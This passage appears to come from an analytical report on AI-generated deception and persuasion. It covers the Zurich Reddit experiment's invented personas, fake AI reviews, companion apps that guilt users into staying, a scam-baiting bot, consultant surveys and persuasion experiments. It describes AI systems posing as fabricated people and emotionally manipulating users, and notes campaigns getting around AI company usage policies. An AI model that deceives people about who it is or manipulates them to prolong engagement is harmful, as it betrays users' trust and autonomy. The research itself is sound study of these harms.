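Some accounts claimed to belong to a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments released by the forum's moderators and found that 43 per cent claimed some identity in the first person. About 65 per cent appealed to personal experience, but only 4 per cent to formal credentials. Some of the identities were ordinary, such as working in technology, so the examples above aren't typical. But all of the personal experience was fictional, and people on this forum often offer their experience as evidence.

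In a draft they later withdrew, the researchers reported that personalised comments won a delta 18 per cent of the time and unpersonalised ones 17 per cent. A model trained on the forum's past successful comments won one 9 per cent of the time, and human commenters about 3 per cent. This comparison overstates the software's advantage, because the human figure includes people who quickly wrote a single line, while the system posted only the top-ranked of sixteen candidate replies. Profiling the users, perhaps the most intrusive part of the study, seems to have made almost no difference.

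The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the study "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The researchers decided not to publish.

The faculty's ethics committee reviewed the study and called it "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules fully, but a university spokesperson told 404 Media that this advice wasn't legally binding. The moderators complained that the researchers had switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without returning to the committee. The university at first stood by its approval but disclosed that the principal investigator had received a warning,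 according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). It then promised stricter review and consultation with online communities before future experiments.

### The defence of research benefit

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but argued that the topic's "high societal importance" justified it. The software developer Simon Willison quotes their statement alongside the moderators' reply that there was no need to experiment on people who hadn't consented. The researchers also argued that disclosing the AI would have made the study unworkable.

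They had a point about realism. People who sign up for a study and know they are talking to a machine may argue differently from people who think they have met a stranger with a painful past. But *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) shows how much researchers can still learn from such volunteers. In its four studies, participants gave consent and knew that the other party was an AI. The researchers warned them that information might be inaccurate, and corrected the false claims before anyone exposed to them left. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, likewise found that their bot had its effect even when people knew it was AI. The University of Zurich's own political science department helped to fund that study.

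Neither study measures what a hidden AI does on a real forum, and some research questions do require a lie. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) used automated accounts to give awards to Reddit users. Some accounts introduced themselves as bots and one as a human "longtime fan and lurker", so that the experiment could compare the two. The researchers didn't ask for consent, and planned to explain the study in a public post when they published it. One can object to this experiment too, but the false claim was small and the comparison depended on it.

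The Zurich experiment fails this test of necessity. The researchers wanted to know whether AI could change minds on a live forum, and they might have needed to hide the AI to find out, but they didn't need a fictional rape survivor. Instructing the AI not to invent a biography would have removed the worst deception and still let them test the main question. It might also have produced a more useful answer, since nobody can now tell how much of the effect came from the arguments and how much from the invented lives.

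### Reviews by nobody

Companies can also use AI to fake customer reviews. In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, brought a case against Rytr, a company that sold an AI writing assistant. One of the assistant's features wrote testimonials and reviews. A subscriber could enter a few words and get a detailed review containing claims the subscriber had never supplied. Some subscribers generated hundreds of reviews, and a few generated tens of thousands.

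Rytr agreed to stop selling the feature. Two of the five commissioners had dissented, arguing that an honest customer might want help with a first draft and that the complaint didn't identify any published deceptive reviews. In December 2025, after a change in leadership, the commission set the order aside as legally unsound and a burden on AI innovation.

The dissenters were right that the case shows only what the tool could do and has no evidence that a shopper relied on a fake review. But their example of the honest customer doesn't explain the heaviest users, because nobody has tens of thousands of sincere opinions about products. A marketing agency might draft reviews for many clients' real customers, but it would still have to find those customers and ask them what they thought.

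In November 2023, the website Futurism reported that *Sports Illustrated* had published product reviews under the names of writers who didn't seem to exist. The biography of one, "Drew Ortiz", described a life spent outdoors, and his portrait was for sale on a website of AI-generated faces. The magazine's publisher, the Arena Group, said that an outside company, AdVon Commerce, had supplied the articles and had assured it that humans wrote and edited them under pen names. The Arena Group removed the articles and ended the partnership.

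Even if AdVon's assurance was true, the reviews could still mislead readers, who want to know whether a reviewer has used the product. Pen names are an old and mostly harmless custom, but a product review under the name and face of an invented outdoorsman implies experience that may not exist.

Companies usually defend such uses of AI as efficient, and often they are. Software can help a customer finish a review or a small shop describe its stock. A fair test of this defence is whether the company would still benefit if the use of AI were disclosed. If the saving comes from faster writing, disclosure should do the company little harm. If the text works only because readers believe a customer or an outdoorsman wrote it, the company is benefiting from their mistake as well as from the software.

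### Goodbyes in companion apps

An AI product can also influence its users without misleading them about any of this. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) studied how companion apps, chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners, respond when users say goodbye. They tested six popular apps with 200 farewells each, using a language model to play the user. At five of the apps, an average of 37 per cent of replies used an emotional tactic to delay the user's departure, with rates from 13.5 per cent at Chai to 59 per cent at PolyBuzz.

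In some replies, the companion complained that the user was leaving too soon or made the user feel guilty for going. In others, it tempted the user to stay with something interesting, such as a photograph it had supposedly just taken. In a few, it described grabbing the user by the arm.

The researchers then tested these tactics in experiments with about 3,300 American adults. The most effective ones produced up to 14 times as many messages after the goodbye as a neutral farewell did. People stayed out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment, and the annoyed ones wrote back to argue. Manipulative farewells also made people more inclined to give up the app and criticise it to others, so a company that uses them may hold users' attention for a few more minutes but damage its reputation.

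This is manipulation more than deceptive content. The user knows that the speaker is a chatbot and which company's app it is, and the message contains no claims about public events or other people's opinions. It does contain falsehoods, since the companion took no photograph and is probably not lonely. But correcting them or adding a disclosure label wouldn't help much, because a user who already knows that the character is software can still feel rude for leaving.

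The study doesn't show that any company chose these tactics deliberately. A model can learn them from fiction, or from training that rewards long conversations. Replika, whose app used the tactics in 31 per cent of the tests, told *Wired* that its companion lets users log off easily and encourages breaks. The sixth app, a wellbeing product called Flourish, never used them, so companion chatbots don't have to work this way.

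### Wasting a scammer's time

Few people object when a company uses AI to lie to criminals. In November 2024 the British phone company O2 introduced Daisy, an AI with the voice of an elderly woman. Daisy chats to phone scammers about knitting and family for as long as they will listen, so that they can't rob anyone else in that time. Software transcribes what the caller says, a language model composes a rambling answer and a synthetic voice reads it out. O2 put Daisy's phone numbers on lists that scammers use to find easy victims. The company said Daisy had kept some callers on the line for 40 minutes.

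Daisy is entirely made up, whereas the Talarico video at least used a real person's words. The deception is acceptable largely because of whom it reaches and how little it harms them. The caller is trying to steal from a pensioner, so has no good claim to an honest answer, and also chose to ring and can hang up at any moment. The users of r/changemyview, by contrast, had only asked for an argument. No regulator or shopper relies on Daisy's opinions, and O2 announced the scheme to the public.

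Accurate targeting matters much more here than good intentions. The Zurich researchers also meant well, and police departments say they need AI personas to catch traffickers, though the same product is also offered for use against student protesters. A scam-baiting bot that answered ordinary calls would waste the time of survey workers and people who had dialled a wrong number. Even a genuine scammer may be acting under duress, since criminal groups in South-East Asia force trafficked people to run online frauds and punish some who miss their targets. This is a reason to design bots that waste callers' time without humiliating or threatening them.

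## Interviews and surveys: what restrains the people who make this content

To learn what a campaign or company considered and rejected, researchers have to ask the people who do the work, because published content can show only what it did. The main interviews are by Daepp and colleagues, in Taiwan and India, and by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American technology policy advocacy group. The main surveys are by the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), the industry's trade body. Most of the interviewees described 2024, when campaigns made few deceptive deepfakes.

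### Creators in India

Daepp and colleagues interviewed 72 people, for a total of 64 hours, around the 2024 elections. The 35 in Taiwan were "defenders", such as fact-checkers, officials and researchers. The 37 in India included defenders too, but also consultants, influencers and founders of AI start-ups who made political content themselves. The study's findings on creators' motives therefore come only from India, and from fewer than 37 people. People who spread deepfakes of candidates in Taiwan can face prison, and the researchers think this threat probably had a similar effect there, but they interviewed no creators in Taiwan who could confirm it.

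Indian creators were very conscious of the law. One influencer said that an arrest had made him more careful about facts. Several start-up founders said they turned down "unethical" requests because of the legal risk. One founder, Divyendra Singh Jadoun, stopped making deepfakes for a time after a fake video of the actress Rashmika Mandanna dominated the news and the prime minister called for a ban. Jadoun later joined other technologists in pledging transparency and began visibly watermarking his work. A misleading portrayal can lead to a defamation charge in India, so a watermark or a cartoonish style is an easy way to reduce the risk.

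Creators also feared for their reputations. Balram Vishwakarma, who founded a social media marketing firm, said he had been tempted at 21 to "make a quick buck", but the industry was so small that anyone caught doing something shady would stop getting work.

People judge a clip against what they already know, which limited what a fake could achieve. Eve Chiu, who runs the Taiwan FactCheck Center, recognised that a video of an American politician backing a Taiwanese party was fake because a real endorsement would have caused an international outcry. Deceptive deepfakes appeared mainly in short periods when the facts were unsettled, such as border skirmishes and the media blackout before a vote.

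Technical safeguards seemed to matter less. Technologists avoided AI companies' restrictions by running open models on their own machines. Campaigns got around platforms' limits by hiring influencers, paying content farms or messaging voters directly. A small fee did seem to work. After the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs began charging about a dollar a month, Indian fact-checkers saw fewer clones made with its software. Almost anyone could afford the fee, but paying it linked a user to a real identity, so it probably worked by making users easier to trace.

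These restraints depend on having a reputation to protect, as parties and consultants do but troll farms don't. Daepp and colleagues therefore expected social pressure to prevent most hostile deepfakes of candidates, while less risky uses such as AI-reworded posts spread. The American campaign of 2026 supports their explanation of what restrains campaigns more than their forecast that the restraint would hold. American party committees face no federal rule on deepfakes, and if a committee also doesn't expect voters to mind, it has little of the fear that the Indian creators described.

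The interviews may make creators look more cautious than they are. The researchers found participants through personal contacts, paid those in India between $100 and $400, and let them choose whether to appear under their own names. Someone who makes anonymous smears for a living is unlikely to volunteer. The creators who took part had good reason to sound scrupulous, since future clients might read the paper.

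### American campaigns in 2024

*Promise and Peril* (Jackson and Harper, 2025) draws on 20 interviews with consultants from both parties, companies that sell AI to campaigns, and people in the technology industry. Ten took place before the November 2024 election and ten after. Jackson and Harper concluded that most of that year's misuse of AI had not come from campaigns themselves.

In Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025), Tim Harper said the main restraint was the belief among campaign staff and consultants that voters would punish a candidate who made deepfakes. In a newsletter (2025), CDT instead credited AI companies' policies with helping to prevent harmful uses. Both could be true, but at least one campaign easily got around those policies. OpenAI suspended chatbots that imitated Dean Phillips and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. for their own presidential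 campaigns, and Kennedy's chatbot returned after switching to another company's model.

If Harper is right, the restraint in 2024 rested on a guess about voters that hardly anyone had tested. Campaigns can quickly stop believing such a guess once a few of them abandon restraint without obvious harm. By November 2025 Harper thought this was happening in both parties. He cited AI videos from the White House and Donald Trump that denigrated protesters and opponents, which some people had condemned but others had not.

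Harper's warning was partly based on events after the interviews, which ended in December 2024, but it still proved more accurate than some predictions from inside the industry. David Kanevsky, a Republican pollster whose firm helps run the AAPC's surveys, told NOTUS in autumn 2025 that he expected AI to help consultants behind the scenes rather than appear in the ads voters see. He was partly right, because AI ads made up a small share of all spending in 2026, but in some states they were hard for voters to miss.

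### What consultants consider ethical

AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2025) reports a spring 2025 survey of 200 current and former members and quotes from 15 longer interviews. The AAPC's foundation commissioned the survey with sponsorship from Microsoft. AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026) reports the association's March 2026 survey of 213 members. Both surveys asked consultants to judge hypothetical uses of AI, with and without disclosure. The table gives the percentage who called each use unethical.

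| Use of AI | 2025, disclosed | 2025, undisclosed | 2026, disclosed | 2026, undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic audio of a candidate reading a quotation from a printed article | 46% | 84% | 40% | 76% |
| Invented voters presented as "typical supporters" | 73% | 96% | 69% | 91% |
| Edits that change the context, such as adding a crowd | 63% | 90% | not reported | not reported |

At least nine in ten consultants rejected using invented supporters without a notice, and most rejected it even with a notice. They were much more tolerant of putting a real quotation into a synthetic voice, as long as the ad disclosed it.

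That is close to the defence of the Talarico video, which the NRSC released while the second survey was under way. But the hypothetical case is easier to defend, because the Talarico video had a faint label and invented asides. Republican consultants called the disclosed audio in the hypothetical case ethical by 48 per cent to 36, while Democratic consultants split evenly at 45 per cent each. Campaigns and Elections' *Consultants Reckon With the Rise of the ‘Deep-Not-So-Fake’* had already discussed the NRSC's earlier video of Chuck Schumer.

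Both surveys asked about two of the same uses, in four versions altogether, and disapproval of each version fell slightly between the surveys. With about 200 people in each survey, much of that could be chance. Misleading deepfakes remained the most common worry, and about two-thirds of consultants wanted more government regulation in both years. In 2026, 82 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans were in favour of it.

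The surveys measure what consultants approve of, which may differ from what they do. Consultants give up nothing by calling an undisclosed fake unethical in an anonymous questionnaire. Still, the answers are good evidence that American consultants can recognise deception.

### The profession's own ban

In May 2023, after a unanimous board vote, the consultants' association AAPC (2023) declared that its code of ethics prohibits deepfakes in campaigns. It said a disclaimer would not excuse one, threatened members with sanctions, and urged media companies to refuse deepfake ads. It also barred such ads from its awards, the Pollies.

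Taken literally, the part about disclaimers is stricter than most state laws and many of the association's own members. But the policy defines a deepfake as near-realistic content "intended to lead voters to deceptive conclusions", and it protects satire that uses accurate images and quotations. A consultant accused over something like the Talarico video could reply that the quotations were real and that nobody meant to deceive. Because the definition depends on intent, the accused consultant would also hold the best evidence on that question.

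The ban on awards hasn't kept such ads out of the competition. In the 2026 survey, a Democratic consultant who had judged that year's Pollies described entries that used AI to create "falsified video content of opposing candidates". This single anonymous comment doesn't establish how many such entries there were or whether any won, but it does show that some consultants were willing to submit this work to their peers three years after the association condemned it.

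The association has since worked to help members follow the law. AAPC's *A Practical Guide for Campaigns Navigating Synthetic Media Laws* introduces its guide to state deepfake rules and calls the rules across 26 states a "costly and confusing patchwork". This doesn't contradict the 2023 ban, but compliance is a much lower standard, because a campaign can satisfy many state laws with the kind of disclaimer that the association had called insufficient.

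### Why restraint weakened

Spending on AI ads rose from almost nothing in 2024 to at least $137 million by mid-October 2026. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) also found rising use and non-disclosure. People in and around the business have suggested several reasons for the growth: politicians are copying their leaders, competition pushes campaigns to use AI, the tools have become cheaper, and nobody gets punished.

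**Imitation** could work through voters or through politicians. *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) predicted that years of deepfaked memes from the White House would desensitise voters by 2026. FiftyPlusOne suggests that Trump's fondness for AI gave Republican candidates a "permission structure". The Republican lead in AI ads fits both ideas, but it would also fit if Democrats were simply warier of the technology. The Democratic National Committee barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude, though it allowed Google's Gemini. The Democratic strategist Larry Huynh told Axios that he saw more scepticism in his own party.

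Politicians sometimes imitate a leader of the other party. Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, has tried to copy Trump's online style and posted AI images of Trump as Marie Antoinette. Nobody would mistake these images for photographs, so although they are evidence that a leader's style spreads, they don't show that deception spreads too.

**Competition** for attention came up often. Andrew Cuomo's spokesman, Rich Azzopardi, told NOTUS that ads for the New Jersey governor's race were flooding New York television, and that the campaign wanted "an uncanny valley of cartoonishness" to stand out. Like the Indian creators, Cuomo's team deliberately made the AI obvious. Campaigns and Elections' *Political Pros Weigh the Pros and Cons of AI* quotes a Republican ad maker who said that AI ads get attention because "the media loves to cover it". The article's example is Mike Collins's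 deepfake of Jon Ossoff, which drew criticism from Democrats and some Republicans but also national coverage. Criticism is a weak deterrent to a little-known candidate who needs publicity. But campaigns needed attention just as much in 2024, so competition alone can't explain the timing.

**Cheaper tools** explain the timing better. Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2, which generate video from written instructions, both came out in 2025. An NRSC spokesperson told NOTUS that AI could save "thousands of dollars and hours, if not days, of work". Julie Sweet, the AAPC's advocacy director, pointed to small campaigns that need many online ads but don't have $200,000 for production. Lower costs explain an increase in AI video of every kind, but not why a campaign would use the software to imitate an opponent rather than to replace stock footage. Sweet's explanation also doesn't fit the NRSC, which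 is not a small campaign.

**Weak punishment** best fits what consultants told Jackson and Harper. If fear of voters held campaigns back in 2024, they would have less reason to hold back once they lost that fear. The law did little to restrain them. Harper noted that many state laws require disclosure without stopping the content, and an AAPC survey found in 2026 that most consultants knew about such laws or proposals but were not yet changing their work. One Democratic consultant in that survey warned that without real consequences, "whichever side is the most ruthless in making stuff up" would have an unfair advantage.

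These explanations can all be true at once. Cheap software lets a campaign try a deepfake, and a president's example makes the attempt seem normal. If nothing bad happens to the campaign, its rivals have a reason to do the same.

Interviews can uncover such pressures, but they are a poor way to rank them. Practitioners are almost the only source on the jobs they refused, since a deepfake that nobody made leaves no other trace. But people often can't tell which of several motives was decisive, and they may have reasons to prefer one answer. The NRSC's spokesperson had donors who like thrift, and Azzopardi was defending an ad that had been mocked. The explanation from weak punishment depends on consultants no longer expecting voters to punish a deepfake, but the evidence for that change comes mostly from what campaigns later did. The CDT's interviews ended in 2024, and the AAPC's ethics questions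 don't cover this expectation.

In the surveys, consultants' ethical judgements had barely changed by March 2026, just before the number of AI ads rose sharply, so a broad shift in attitudes to deception is unlikely to have caused the rise. More probably, some campaigns became willing to do things that most consultants still disapproved of, or to use the kind of labelled impersonation on which consultants were divided.

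To separate the other causes, researchers would need to follow the same consultants through two elections, or compare similar races in states with strict laws and states with weak ones.

### What voters say they accept

Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, studied more than 7,600 Americans and divided campaigns' uses of AI into operations, voter outreach and deception. They found that people generally dislike AI in campaigns, but how much they object depends on the use. In a poll of 1,568 likely voters for the AAPC's foundation, nearly all rejected fake videos of opponents, but they were divided about milder uses. Greenwood (2026) reported in *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics* that 51 per cent of them considered it unacceptable to write fundraising emails and texts with undisclosed AI.

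Disclosure made little difference to voters. It lowered disapproval from 51 to 46 per cent for the fundraising messages, from 84 to 80 per cent for a clone of the voice of the campaign's own candidate, and from 95 to 93 per cent for a fake video of an opponent. Among consultants, disclosure had nearly halved disapproval of the synthetic quotation. The comparison isn't exact, because the consultants were judging words the candidate had really said, while voters were asked about invented words in the question on opponents. Even so, consultants who think a label makes an impersonation acceptable probably shouldn't assume that voters agree.

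Voters who tell pollsters they disapprove of a campaign's use of AI may still vote for its candidate. In September 2025, 71 per cent of people told the Pew Research Center that they would like a candidate less if they learned that AI had written a campaign speech. Few will learn that about a speech, and those who do will have other reasons for choosing a candidate. Sweet said the practical test for campaigns is whether the technology helps them "get to 50 percent plus one". Experiments can test whether AI helps campaigns win votes better than opinion polls can.

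*43% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (Rafferty, 2026) reports the result of a Scripps News/Talker Research poll in October. The true share could be higher, because people who never discovered the deception can't report it, or lower, because people who now distrust every ad may count genuine footage as fake. People are evidently unsure when they are looking at AI output. In the AAPC Foundation's poll, about four in ten voters had got election information from an AI-generated search summary, but only 53 per cent of those knew that AI had written it.

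### Partisans and government content

Polls offer only indirect evidence on whether partisans excuse their own side. When 95 per cent of likely voters reject fake videos of opponents, large majorities of both parties' supporters must reject them in principle. Even if the other 5 per cent all belonged to a party that made up 45 per cent of the sample, about 89 per cent of that party's supporters would still have called the practice unacceptable.

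However, the question was about campaigns in general. A voter could sincerely condemn fake videos and still decide that one from a candidate they favoured was only a joke, or that the target deserved it. In a Siena University/New York Times poll from May 2026, cited by FiftyPlusOne, 42 per cent of Democrats and 27 per cent of Republicans called AI mostly bad. So Republicans may tolerate their party's AI ads out of loyalty, or because they mind AI less whoever uses it. A researcher could test these explanations by showing people the same fake and varying only which party appears to have made it.

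There is even less evidence on trust in government content. In a Marist University poll in March 2026, 85 per cent of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. That result doesn't separate suspicion of a ministry from suspicion of a party or an anonymous account. None of these polls measured whether people believe the photographs and videos their government publishes, or whether that belief changed after the White House posted its altered picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong in January.

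Hany Farid's warning that such posts make official images harder to believe is therefore still plausible but unmeasured. A single new poll wouldn't settle it, because Americans tend to trust the federal government more when their own party holds the White House. A Democrat who doubts an official photograph in 2026 may have doubted the administration's words just as much in 2025. A convincing study would need to ask the same people repeatedly how much they trust official images and official statements. If trust in the images fell faster than trust in the statements, synthetic media would be a more likely cause than partisan dislike.

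## Experiments: whether the content works and whether labels help

The campaign staff who avoided deepfakes in 2024 were guessing how voters would react, and experiments can test such guesses. If researchers randomly choose who sees a message, they can attribute later differences in opinion to the message rather than to the kind of people who saw it. The evidence is strongest on AI that tries to persuade people in conversation, where several studies had thousands of participants.

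### Changing minds in a chat window

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest study, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statements again. The control group had no persuasive conversation. A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points further than the control group, and xAI's Grok-3 moved them 9.1 points further. A conversation with another OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, was about 50% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

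Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear benefit from conversation or from tailoring messages to the reader. Their study was smaller than the British one and could easily have missed a difference of three or four points, so the British study probably deserves more weight on conversation. The two studies largely agree on tailoring, since personal information about the participant added less than half a point in the British study. Profiling users also made almost no difference in the University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit.

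Views of presidential candidates are harder to shift. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature*, in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. Support for the candidate it argued for rose by two or three points out of 100, with the largest shifts among that candidate's opponents. Likely Trump voters shifted 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). Lin's team found shifts of ten points or more on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, probably because most people had thought less about psychedelics than about Trump.

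AI has also been more persuasive than skilled humans, at least in typed conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. On policy questions, AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers.

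The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The debaters' messages averaged about 54 words and took a minute and a half to write, while the AI produced almost 300 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. The result may not apply to speech, since a doorstep canvasser doesn't have to type.

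### More claims, more errors

The 2025 study compared eight persuasion strategies, and the most persuasive was to supply facts and evidence. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. But fact-checking rated only 62 per cent of GPT-4o's claims accurate when the model was told to use information, compared with 78 per cent when it was given other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and that 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent in their experiments.

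The errors are probably a by-product of producing so many claims, not the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. The trade-off also isn't inevitable, since training a model to imitate earlier successful conversations made it almost five points more accurate without a measurable loss of persuasive power.

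That is only partly reassuring, because the audience doesn't seem to notice errors. In the 2026 study, people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how much of what it told them was wrong. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal persuasion. A campaign therefore has little to gain from telling its chatbot to lie, but it also has little incentive to check what the chatbot tells voters, and could mislead thousands of them without anyone on the staff deciding to.

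The errors may also be more common on one political side. Lin and colleagues instructed their models to stay factual, but in every country they studied, the models promoting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

### How long the effect lasts

Between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect in the 2025 study remained a month later, and about a third of the effect remained in the *Nature* study. The 2026 study contacted participants again five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

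So a conversation in October may still matter in November, but one held the previous winter probably won't matter much. The remaining 1.9 points are also evidence that participants weren't just telling researchers what they wanted to hear, since they would have had little reason to keep that up for most of a year.

### Paid volunteers and ordinary voters

Most of these participants were paid volunteers from Prolific, a research recruitment website. Those in the *Nature* study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Participants in the 2025 study could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average, so they evidently didn't find the conversations tedious. Still, they had set aside time to take part, unlike a voter who gets a political text while cooking dinner.

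Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tried to test persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The hidden campaign moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

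If the groups were of similar size, one point is hard to tell from zero. The comparison is also better evidence about opportunity than about secrecy, because the stealthy chatbot had to wait for its user to raise the subject, while the open one had a whole conversation about it. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, since a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. That seems right for most operators. A company could make its chatbot bring up politics more often, but users might notice and leave.

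Campaigns ran their own trials in 2026, but the known ones had no control group. Deseret News (2026) reported that a Democratic-aligned group, Defend Our Courts, hired the company Convos to text more than a million voters before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election. The texts led to more than 10,000 conversations with a chatbot in under three weeks. The chatbot introduced itself as a virtual assistant and targeted undecided voters, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. The group's candidate, Chris Taylor, won, but without a control group, nobody can say whether the chatbot helped.

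Javaid (2026) reports figures from another firm, Vector Political, in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. Marty Santalucia, a partner, said that 5 to 10 per cent of people reply and that 10 to 20 per cent of those continue for ten texts or more. The company had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts, which is similar to the rate in Wisconsin. The figures come from a company that sells the service and so has no reason to understate them.

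### From points to votes

The Wisconsin campaign offers a stated audience for working out what such an effect might be worth:

extra votes = people texted × share who converse × shift in support × share of the shift left on election day × turnout

The first column below uses the Wisconsin numbers and a three-point shift, the upper end of the two-to-three-point range in the *Nature* study, of which a third lasted a month. The second column assumes that one person in ten has a full conversation, which is generous because Santalucia's 10 per cent includes people who reply only once. The last column uses the 12-point shift from the policy experiments and assumes that none of it fades.

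| | Wisconsin numbers | Ten times as many conversations | Much stronger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People texted | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share who converse | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| Shift in support | 3 points | 3 points | 12 points |
| Share left on election day | one-third | one-third | all |
| Turnout | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| **Extra votes** | **60** | **600** | **720** |

If every extra vote came from the opponent, the candidate's lead would grow by twice as much. The turnout figure is an assumption, and so is treating three points on a support scale as three votes per hundred people. The second assumption may well be wrong, because *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated. Undecided voters might shift more than the participants in the experiments did, and people who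 dislike political texts might become less supportive of the candidate.

Even so, the estimate of 60 votes is unlikely to be so far off that the true number would decide an election. An advertisement that reached the same million people would need a lasting effect of only a hundredth of a percentage point to win 60 votes. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one point, which seems small next to the chatbot's effect.

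The number of people a chatbot reaches therefore matters more than how well it argues, and this affects who could benefit from hiding an AI. A bot that poses as a neighbour might get more people to answer, even if it argues no better than one that identifies itself. A company that already runs a popular chatbot doesn't need to persuade people to reply. If Kalla's one-point shift is real, it would mean 100,000 changed answers among ten million users. This figure is speculative, but it is far larger than any campaign's texting programme achieves.

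### Deepfakes against older fakes

A deepfake video can deceive many people without being more deceptive than audio or text. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025), Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger presented invented scandals about Senator Elizabeth Warren to a large sample of Americans as deepfake video, audio or text. Nearly half of those who saw the video believed the scandal had happened, as did a similar share of those who got the audio or text.

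The videos in that experiment were made several years before the 2026 campaign, and the technology has improved greatly since. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* reports a more recent Utah Valley University study suggesting that viewers now struggle to tell deepfakes from genuine media. The deepfakes were as persuasive as genuine media and got equal or higher credibility scores. But the Utah study compared deepfakes with real recordings, whereas Barari and colleagues compared them with simpler forms of misinformation, such as false headlines, so a deepfake could be as persuasive as a genuine video and still be little more persuasive than a false headline.

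AI-written text can also persuade people. *When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026) cites an experiment by Josh Goldstein and colleagues in which 43.5 per cent of people agreed with a propaganda claim after reading an article by GPT-3, an early language model, compared with 24.4 per cent of a control group. The human-written propaganda used as GPT-3's template did slightly better. Current models would probably close that gap, but ministries and parties may still use them mainly because they write faster and more cheaply than staff.

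None of this shows how much the Talarico video added to the old posts it was based on. An experiment could measure this by showing some people the posts as text and others the synthetic reading, then asking how extreme, proud and sincere the candidate seemed. Hackenburg and colleagues note that video has had only a slight advantage over text in research on ordinary political messages. That gives a weak reason to expect a small difference here, but unlike the Talarico video, those videos didn't make their subject gloat.

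### Reworded posts and the false crowd

A campaign can mislead people about how many others hold a view without convincing them of any particular post. Saloni Dash and colleagues studied this in *The Persuasive Potential of AI-Paraphrased Information at Scale* (2025). They had ChatGPT reword repeated messages from two American disinformation campaigns, producing the AIPasta that consultants in India described. They then assigned 1,200 Americans to the identical posts, the reworded posts or a control condition.

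Reworded posts made people think that more of the public agreed with the campaign's general story, while identical posts did not. The reworded posts also increased belief in the specific false claim, but only among people of some political leanings. When compared directly, the two kinds of post did not differ significantly on most measures, so the study is stronger evidence that AIPasta can create a false impression of agreement than that it works better than identical posts.

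A more certain benefit of rewording was concealment, because software for detecting AI text failed to catch the paraphrases. That matters to a platform looking for fake accounts, and perhaps also to an agency with 20,000 emails about gas heaters. But the experiment tested ordinary readers of social media posts, and a regulator who sees thousands of different letters might be more suspicious than they were, or more impressed.

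### What a label does to the viewer

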